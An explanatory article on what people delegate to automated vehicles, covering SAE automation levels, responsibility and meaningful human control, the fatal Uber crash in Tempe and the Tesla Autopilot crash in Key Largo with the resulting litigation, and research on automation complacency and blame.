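# What to delegate to autonomous vehicles: driving, weighing hazards, giving advice and leading people

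## The four tasks and the terms used to discuss them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. The term covers both private cars that hold their lane on a highway while a person watches and taxis that carry passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses for many decades, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an engineering body whose automation levels are commonly used by carmakers and lawmakers. Although "autonomous" remains the popular term, SAE International avoids it because in law autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

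Letting a vehicle drive is a form of delegation, which means handing a task to someone or something that then acts in one's place. Delegating a task does not settle who is responsible for the result. A patient who lets a surgeon operate is not responsible for the outcome, but a company that hires a contractor to dig up a street may well be responsible for a broken water pipe. Driving is the task most people have in mind when they talk about autonomous vehicles, but a vehicle can also take over three others: weighing one person's danger against another's, giving advice, and leading people where they go.

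### One trip to a hospital

A woman with a broken wrist rides to the hospital in an automated car. The car pulls away from the curb, keeps to its lane, brakes for a red light and starts again. All of this is driving, and given her injury, she gives up little by leaving it to the car.

Halfway there, the car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while a truck approaches from the other direction. The car can stay behind the cyclist until the truck has gone by, which delays a woman in pain. It can pass close to the cyclist, or it can give the cyclist plenty of room and pass closer to the truck. Choosing among these options is weighing hazards, which means deciding how to distribute danger among the people a maneuver could harm.

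Engineers usually express the danger as risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Calculating the risk does not settle which manoeuvre to choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a narrow pass carries a 2-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a severity of 10, and a 1-in-a-million chance of striking the truck, with a severity of 6 for the woman. Per million passes, the risk is 20 for him and 6 for her, or 26 in all. A wide pass lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist to 0.5 in a million but raises the chance of striking the truck to 4 in a million. The risk is then 5 for him and 24 for her, or 29 in all. The narrow pass has the lower total, but the wide pass cuts the cyclist's risk to a quarter of what it was, and he has no bodywork around him and gains nothing from her trip. Better measurements would make the numbers more accurate, but an engineer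 would still have to decide whether the total or the cyclist's share matters more.

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) counts how much room a car leaves cyclists and pedestrians among the moral choices in ordinary driving. Human drivers make this choice all the time, mostly without noticing. Philosophers have paid more attention to imagined crashes in which a car must hit one group of people or another, an issue Santoni de Sio and Fossa call relatively marginal.

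Before the car set off, its screen had shown two suggested routes, a highway route and a slower one through town, and the woman picked one. If she had been driving an ordinary car, she might have heard a chime as a suggestion to slow down. The suggested routes and the chime are both advice, which a person can follow or ignore. In *Traffic and Safety*, the Dutch traffic psychologist John Michon describes a European project, completed in 1992, on electronic "co-drivers" that would give drivers information, advice and warnings, and intervene only in certain critical circumstances.

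An automated car does more than advise. Fossa (2024) observes in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* that it drives the chosen route itself, whereas a navigation device cannot steer. He imagines a rider who normally wants to avoid a neighborhood she thinks is unsafe, but not on an emergency trip to the hospital. If she cannot tell the car about the exception, it takes the longer route.

Near the hospital entrance, the car stops for a man at the curb and lights up a sign telling him to cross. The car is leading both the man and the woman it carries. Leading people means deciding where they go, either by taking them along a chosen course or by telling them to follow or cross. The man is in one respect worse off than the woman, because she ordered the car and he delegated nothing to it. If he relies on the sign, he is trusting that the software has allowed for the van in the next lane.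 He can stay on the curb, so the border between leading and advice is not sharp. The difference depends largely on how easily a person can check and refuse what the machine proposes.

### Michon's three kinds of decision and SAE's six levels

In 1985 Michon divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and most of the literature on automation still uses this division. Strategic decisions are about the trip, including whether, when and where to go, by what means and along which route. Tactical decisions are about maneuvers in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to go. Operational decisions are the split-second corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle. On the way to the hospital, the decisions to go and to take the highway were strategic, the decision to pass the cyclist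 was tactical, and the small steering corrections during the pass were operational.

SAE International calls the tactical and operational parts of driving the dynamic driving task, and it bases its levels on how a human and a system divide that task.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Conditions of use |
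|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
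| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any road that a typically skilled driver could manage |

A large change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human must supervise throughout, even with both hands off the wheel. "Driver assistance" is a convenient name for all these levels, although SAE uses the phrase only for Level 1. From Level 3 up, the machine is an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is switched on. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only under set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or a mapped part of a city. Level 5 has no such limits. A Level 3 system may signal a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. When it cannot or should not continue, it performs a minimal-risk maneuver, such as pulling onto the shoulder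 or stopping in its lane.

The manufacturer assigns an SAE level based on how the designers meant the human and the system to share the work, rather than by measurement. A person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the one who must take over. A prototype intended for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. SAE describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and a higher number does not mean a better or safer system.

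The levels are of little use for the other three tasks. They don't cover advice, because SAE does not classify systems that only inform or warn and so leave the driver's role unchanged. They also leave out strategic decisions, such as the choice of route and destination, which are most of what is at stake in carrying people somewhere. A taxi fleet operator's software may plan the route and even select the destination, while the owner of a private car may enter both, and either vehicle can be Level 4.

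Weighing hazards is harder to separate from driving, because planning a maneuver is part of the driving task. From Level 3 upward, the system carries out the pass and so sets the gap. The level does not specify how wide the gap should be or who chose the standard, so one car may leave a cyclist one meter and another at the same level one and a half. SAE also counts signaling and gesturing as driving, but it lists them with lights and the horn as ways of making a vehicle conspicuous. A flashing lamp that means "I have stopped" and a sign that means "cross now" therefore come under the same entry, though only the sign directs anyone. A person who knows a car's level knows who drives it, but still has to find out about the other three tasks.

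### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose the car takes the narrow pass and its mirror knocks the cyclist down. This raises three questions, and people often answer one while thinking they have answered another.

What caused the fall is a question of fact, usually with several true answers, such as the narrow gap, a gust of wind and mud on a camera. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they ought to have done. If the fleet's mechanic skipped the morning cleaning of the cameras, the mechanic is to blame for that whether or not anyone fell. Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or requires to pay. A statute can make an owner or insurer compensate the cyclist for a defect that no one could have found, even if they did nothing wrong.

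People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

A good safety record doesn't settle any of these questions. If automated cars knocked down half as many cyclists as human drivers do, that would be a strong reason to use them, but a cyclist who was hit could still ask who is accountable for his injuries. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang, who worked on automated cars at a Nissan research center, write in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that being responsible means being accountable and in command as well as numerically safe.

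### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that people may search honestly for someone to blame for what a learning machine did and find no one. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise, which few would dispute, that it is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had control over it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The maker specified its behavior and the operator had a manual, so after an accident one looks for whoever departed from the specification or ignored the manual.

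Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Their behavior comes from training on examples, nobody can read the result as a list of rules, and in some designs the behavior keeps changing in use. The maker and the operator can no longer predict what the machine will do. Matthias argues that neither can fairly be blamed, and that the machine can't be blamed either. Society must either do without such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

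The inference from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody is to blame" is doubtful. An engineer may know that the software misjudges some cyclists without knowing which ones, and somebody still decided to release it in that state. A company that trains its software, freezes it and tests it before release also has more knowledge and control than the maker of the learning machine Matthias describes. The responsibility gap remains only where people tested the car carefully and had no warning, but it still did something terrible. Such cases are real, but they are narrower than the general claim about learning machines.

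Sven Nyholm challenges a different part of the argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that the gap seems wide because people picture the car acting alone. An automated car does act in a limited sense, since it pursues goals and adjusts to its surroundings, but humans set its goals and rules, supervise it, and can stop or change it. Human and car act together, with the humans in charge, so one should ask which human directs the joint activity. In a car with driver assistance, that is plausibly the driver, but in a car that needs no driver, it is more plausibly the people who monitor the fleet's performance and update its software.

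This is a good reply to the idea that no one controls the machine, but it is less helpful to the injured cyclist who wants to know whom to blame. A person in charge of a joint activity can be required to answer questions about it, and perhaps to pay compensation, but is to blame for a particular injury only if they could have known and done better. The reply also depends heavily on the word "supervise". A driver who is formally in charge of a system that almost never errs, and who would have a second or two to notice when it does, directs the car only in a fairly weak sense.

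### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the political debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded it although no one had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what this fuller sense of control would require, and proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing.

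Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The car on the way to the hospital meets this condition if, like a considerate person, it gives the cyclist more room when he wobbles because he is in more danger. A car that kept a fixed gap whatever the cyclist did would fail, even if a person had a hand on the wheel.

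Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognize that he or she is morally responsible for it. An engineer who knows the cameras' limits and approved the car for use in heavy rain probably meets this condition, but an owner who has no idea when the cameras stop working does not, even after signing a form accepting all responsibility.

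SAE strongly discourages using the word "control" on its own because it has different technical, legal and everyday meanings. The theory also gives a reason to follow this advice, since a person operating a car's pedals may not be controlling the car in the theory's sense, while a team in an office may be. Santoni de Sio and Fossa note that the approach requires some human actors to stay in control but leaves open whether the driver is one of them.

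Both conditions are hard to apply. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and the people around one car can want incompatible things. The woman wants to reach the hospital, the cyclist wants more room, and the traffic authority wants everyone to keep to the limit. Tracing doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The two conditions are most useful for finding failures, because they show whether the car failed to respond to something that mattered or whether nobody who understood the car had taken charge of it.

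### Two senses of a rider's autonomy

Besides any responsibility she may bear, the woman with the broken wrist has an interest in user autonomy, the capacity to decide about her own movements and goals. Stayton and colleagues suggest that people who speak of the "autonomous car" mean both a car that runs by itself and "the car that makes me more autonomous". It is uncertain whether a car that runs by itself makes its user more autonomous.

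In 2020, fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission made autonomy one of eight ethical principles for connected and automated vehicles. They called on designers to protect people's "capacity to decide about their movements" and their freedom to set their own ends and pursue their own idea of a good life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa read these as two demands that conflict in the design of cars.

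If autonomy means deciding about one's movements, it includes Michon's tactical and operational decisions. Choices about how fast to go, when to yield and how much room to leave a cyclist reflect what a driver cares about, and a system that makes them bypasses the driver's judgment. Drivers might set some preferences in advance, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that this indirect control would be enough. Autonomy in this sense is a reason to share the driving between human and machine. Their example is conditional automation, but it fits SAE's scheme only loosely, because a Level 3 system does all of the driving while it is switched on. Level 2 is closer to what they describe.

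If autonomy means pursuing one's own idea of a good life, the trip matters more than controlling the car. This sense of autonomy favors full automation, which would let people who cannot drive because of age or disability reach work, friends and doctors without asking for a lift, and let everyone else read or sleep on the way. Shared control offers both groups little, because it requires someone who watches the road and can take over the driving.

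Fossa restates the conflict without resolving it, and finds it doubtful which of the two designs the principle of autonomy supports. The conflict is sharpest if one design has to serve everybody. It hardly arises for the woman with the broken wrist, since she couldn't share the driving tonight even if she wanted to. On another day she might enjoy driving, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa acknowledge that for many people it is itself part of a good life. What SAE calls a dual-mode vehicle would suit her, because a person can drive it for a whole trip or let it drive itself. She could then choose between the two kinds of autonomy for each trip, though she couldn't have both at once. Such a car also helps only people who are able to drive.

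Neither sense gives her authority over the cyclist's safety. She can decide her route and how much to hurry, but passing the cyclist closely shifts danger onto someone who had no say in it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa find in the European report a third kind of autonomy, people's power to influence transport decisions as citizens. They lean toward letting a parliament or government make the final decision on how cars should distribute harm in an unavoidable crash, because a collective body can represent the people outside the car as well as those in it. The same reasoning applies to how much room a car leaves a cyclist.

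## Watching a car that drives itself: the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

A person can let a car drive itself while watching for mistakes. Every car with driver assistance works this way, as does a self-driving prototype with a test driver aboard. The arrangement failed in two fatal American crashes, though it seems cautious to keep a human ready to correct the machine. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the person watching was a trained operator paid by Uber to supervise a test car. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, it was a private owner using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

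### Tempe, 2018: the last six seconds

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system it was developing toward Level 4. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

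The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg | Path the system predicted for her | Other events |
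|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None yet | Vasquez looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left | |
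| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
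| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the system off; the car is doing 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It worked out an object's likely path from its previously tracked positions and the usual goal of objects of that kind. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually follows the lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, it treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of separate objects, each either motionless or moving along the next lane.

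The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that moved in front of the car, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. By the night of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

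Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately because it was worried about false alarms, which could make a car brake violently for nothing. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or for a very abrupt onset of braking. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. After that second, the system would brake up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. If a collision was already certain at that limit, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Police later determined that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road.

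The design relied on Vasquez to use that one second well, but she got no signal when it began. The alarm sounded when it ended, a fifth of a second before the crash.

The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test center, restaged the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, and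 that car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The technical conflict could also be fixed, since Uber moved its radars to another frequency after the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

Vasquez had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their declining watchfulness as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture.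 The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### One criminal case

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so his office passed the question of charges to Yavapai County. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that she found no basis for holding the Uber corporation criminally liable, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa County and advised having an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

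Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The offense was an undesignated felony, which a court can reduce to a misdemeanor if she completes probation.

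The plea did not settle what Vasquez had been looking at. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Soon after the crash, she had told federal investigators that she was using the tablet on which operators reported events, but the tablet's records showed no such use. In every version she was looking away from the road. But if she was looking at work messages, some of the blame would shift to Uber, because an employer that sends messages to someone whose job is to watch the road creates the distraction.

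### Key Largo, 2019: a foot on the accelerator

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in his 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, which made it a Level 2 system. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

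McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator stops the cruise control from slowing the car but leaves the automatic steering on. At the moment of the crash, he was therefore controlling the speed while the car steered, and nobody was watching the road. The road ended at an intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and neither he nor the car stopped. At the trial he said that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to warn him and brake if anything was in the way.

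The two crashes share a label, but the drivers' roles in them differed. Vasquez did not intervene when the car, which was doing all of the driving, made a mistake. McGee was relying on the car for a protection that he had disabled himself, perhaps without realizing it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. McGee, who had settled with them separately, was not a defendant. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 percent. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation figures are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. Most of the $243 million is punitive damages, which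 are meant to punish and deter, so the jury did not scale them to the losses in the same way.

Much of the trial was about what McGee could reasonably have believed. The plaintiffs conceded that he had been careless. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, and that other carmakers chose more modest names, such as "driver assist". The jury also heard public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about how well the system drove. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and that McGee had ignored this while speeding with his foot on the pedal. They pointed out that he had driven through the same intersection dozens of times without trouble, and argued that the difference on the night of the crash was the dropped phone.

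Both arguments can be sound, because a driver can learn the rules from a warning and still get an impression from the system's name of how much those rules matter. The record of safe passages also helps Tesla less than its lawyers suggested, because a driver comes to trust a system too much through dozens of uneventful trips.

By the end of that month, Tesla's lawyers had asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). They objected to the use of Musk's statements, among other things, according to Electrek (2026), a trade site that mixes news with opinion. Electrek also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Judge Beth Bloom refused the request in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal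 (2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and several outside parties took its side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups supported reversal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The Washington Legal Foundation also filed a brief, and its notice about that brief, *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), describes the punitive award as a violation of Florida law and due process because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so that limit would reduce the punitive damages to $127.8 million and Tesla's total payment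 to about $170 million.

In September, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, 2026, Tesla was still urging the judges to vacate the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict stands, but the appeal is unresolved.

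### Why people supervise machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in 1983, in a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated most of the work because they regarded humans as unreliable. Yet the engineers still relied on a human operator to monitor the automated work, do whatever they had not managed to automate, and cope when their own design failed.

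Two tasks remain for such an operator, monitoring and taking over, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Citing vigilance research from around 1950, she wrote that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed.

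Taking over fails because it requires practice and an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Skills decline when people stop using them. Understanding the situation takes time, and Bainbridge mentions that operators used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who takes over from a failing machine has had neither the practice nor the time, and probably faces an unusual situation, since the machine handles the usual ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

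The problem is worse in a car. An operator in a chemical plant may have minutes to work out what is wrong, while Vasquez would have had two to four seconds even if she had been watching. But braking for a person or steering around one is simple, and most adults have practiced it for years, so the loss of skill matters less than the loss of attention, at least while today's drivers still remember how to drive without help.

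This decline in watchfulness over a machine that rarely fails is called automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less complacent when the task is simple, and the more reliable a system is, the more likely its supervisor is to miss a failure. The agency had already found that inattention and over-reliance contributed to two crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

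An example with invented numbers shows why experience makes the problem worse. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its driver looks away a third of the time. On average, he will travel 30,000 miles before the car makes a mistake while he is looking away, and with each of those miles he becomes more convinced that looking away is harmless. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 100,000 miles and he responds by looking away two-thirds of the time, he will miss a mistake once every 150,000 miles. He supervises half as well as before, yet people near the car are safer. Complacency is therefore a poor reason not to improve the machine, but a good reason not to count on the driver as a second safeguard of constant strength, or to build a safety case by multiplying a small chance of machine error by a small chance of human inattention as if the two were independent.

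The Tempe records show that about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she failed to keep watching a road where her experience suggested she wasn't needed. She had driven the 11.2-mile loop in autonomous mode 73 times, a little over 800 miles.

### The moral crumple zone

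Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system, who may barely control it, can take the blame when it fails and so protect the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' or pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

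Blame can fall on the supervisor even when nobody intends it to, because the supervisor is the last person who could have prevented the harm and the lapse is often a single visible act. In Tempe, a camera recorded it. Uber's decisions to delay the brakes, switch off Volvo's system, discard an object's earlier positions and remove the second operator were less visible. Many people made them over many months, and each had a reason that sounded sensible at the time. Uber dropped the second operator about five months before the crash, when a new tablet had made the reporting task easier, and this let it put more cars on the road with the staff it had.

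Elish's term closely fits the criminal outcome in Tempe, since Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. It fits the rest of the case less well. Uber also faced consequences, as it soon settled with Herzberg's family and Arizona's governor ended its testing in the state. Vasquez had little influence over the system's design, which fits Elish's description. But she also had a working brake pedal and a clear view, which gave her a good deal of influence over whether the car hit someone, and the description fits that much less well.

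Elish's pattern fits the Key Largo crash less well. McGee directly controlled the car's speed, and the jury made the manufacturer pay. If the Eleventh Circuit canceled the judgment because his recklessness alone caused the crash, the case would fit better, but McGee would still be an odd example of someone who barely controlled the machine, because he was pressing the accelerator.

### Experiments on shared blame

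Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested whether people in general lean toward blaming the human, which two crashes cannot show. They gave people short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In their first study, each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine, which made four kinds of car. Two of these, the car with two humans and the car with two machines, were hypothetical. The participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined these two ratings because they were so similar, and also combined the ratings of the car and its maker.

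In the first kind of story, the main driver was keeping safely to the road and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In the second kind, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. The Tempe crash resembles the second kind, with a machine as the main driver and a human as backup.

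When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. Among the 786 participants in the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 63 points.

When both erred, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second, in which 382 people rated cars shared by a human and a machine. The gap arose because participants blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human. A machine that was driving received an average blame rating of 68.0 when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a human, though it did the same thing in both stories. In the second study, a fully autonomous car received 75.6, a machine driving with a human backup 59.5, and a machine backing up a human 48.5.

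Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so the ratings do not support the idea that people forgive machines more because they expect less of them. The leniency toward machines also disappeared in a third study, in which 586 participants rated shared cars whose drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues infer that the public will underreact to the faults of partly automated cars. Relying on juries to discipline manufacturers could therefore fail, so they suggest regulation by federal law instead. The Benavides verdict only partly fits this prediction. The jury gave the human twice as much responsibility as the company, as the experiments would predict, although McGee's foot on the accelerator could explain that without any bias. But it also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors hear weeks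 of evidence about a company's conduct and can punish it separately from dividing up the fault, whereas participants in the experiments read a few sentences about an anonymous car. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect bias in first reactions and news coverage than in the verdict of a long trial.

### What drivers feel when they share the steering

Blame is supposed to depend on control, so it matters whether people in partly automated cars have control and whether they feel they do. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to measure meaningful human control from the driver's perspective in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

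Twenty-four drivers used a simulator at Delft University of Technology that had a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel that could push back, and no pedals. The car held 50 km/h on a two-lane country road, and the drivers steered past slower vehicles and motorcycles with oncoming traffic in the other lane. Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it. In every automated run, the car at some point steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and would hit him unless the driver corrected it.

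The automation shared the steering in one of two ways. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously, and the driver felt the automation's steering through the wheel. In traded control, only one of them steered at a time. The automation stopped steering when the driver pushed harder than a set threshold and gradually resumed when the driver let go.

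Drivers reacted to the failure sooner under shared control, and the car kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. This fits Bainbridge's account, because a person who is already steering has less to catch up on when the automation fails. The more the drivers' steering conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car had understood them. The car had no understanding of any driver, since it followed a fixed path that the researchers had recorded in advance. A well-tuned steering wheel can evidently make people feel that a car is cooperating with them when it isn't.

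The most troubling result is that drivers who reacted later felt more in control. The researchers had expected the opposite. They considered that confident drivers may have grown complacent, but this fits poorly with the comparison between the two modes, because drivers under shared control both felt more in control and reacted sooner. Another possibility is that a late correction has to be large, and a large correction feels more like being in charge. Under either explanation, drivers' sense of control is weak evidence that they are in control.

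Drivers who intervened more often did not report feeling more responsible. In their written comments, some said they felt responsible because they had to supervise the system or because they distrusted it, and one driver knew they were responsible even while not steering. Others felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, when their hands were off the wheel, or when the car forced them into a move.

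George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method, since the participants were few, young and from one university. The study is also limited as a guide to the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo, because the researchers warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in every automated run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. Complacency grows when failures are rare, so the experiment shows how people handle a failure they expect. Vasquez, by contrast, had gone about 19 minutes since her last takeover, on a route she knew well.

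### Is it fair to blame someone who agreed to watch?

One could object that, even if attention fades, Vasquez took a paid job to watch the road. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge, according to NHPR. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on pedestrians who step out in front of a car, and had forbidden phones. On this view, people who accept a duty that protects others, knowing what it involves, can't complain of blame when they neglect it and someone dies.

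This is right about the phone. Research on vigilance explains why people who are trying to watch miss things, but starting a television show is still a voluntary act. The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. The two descriptions are compatible, because weeks in which nothing goes wrong can persuade someone that a show will do no harm, and she still chooses to put it on. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites doesn't help Vasquez much either, because she was looking down repeatedly from early in the trip. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her place could reasonably have responded instantly. Nobody who waited for the alarm could have, but her task was to watch the road, which would have given her several seconds to respond.

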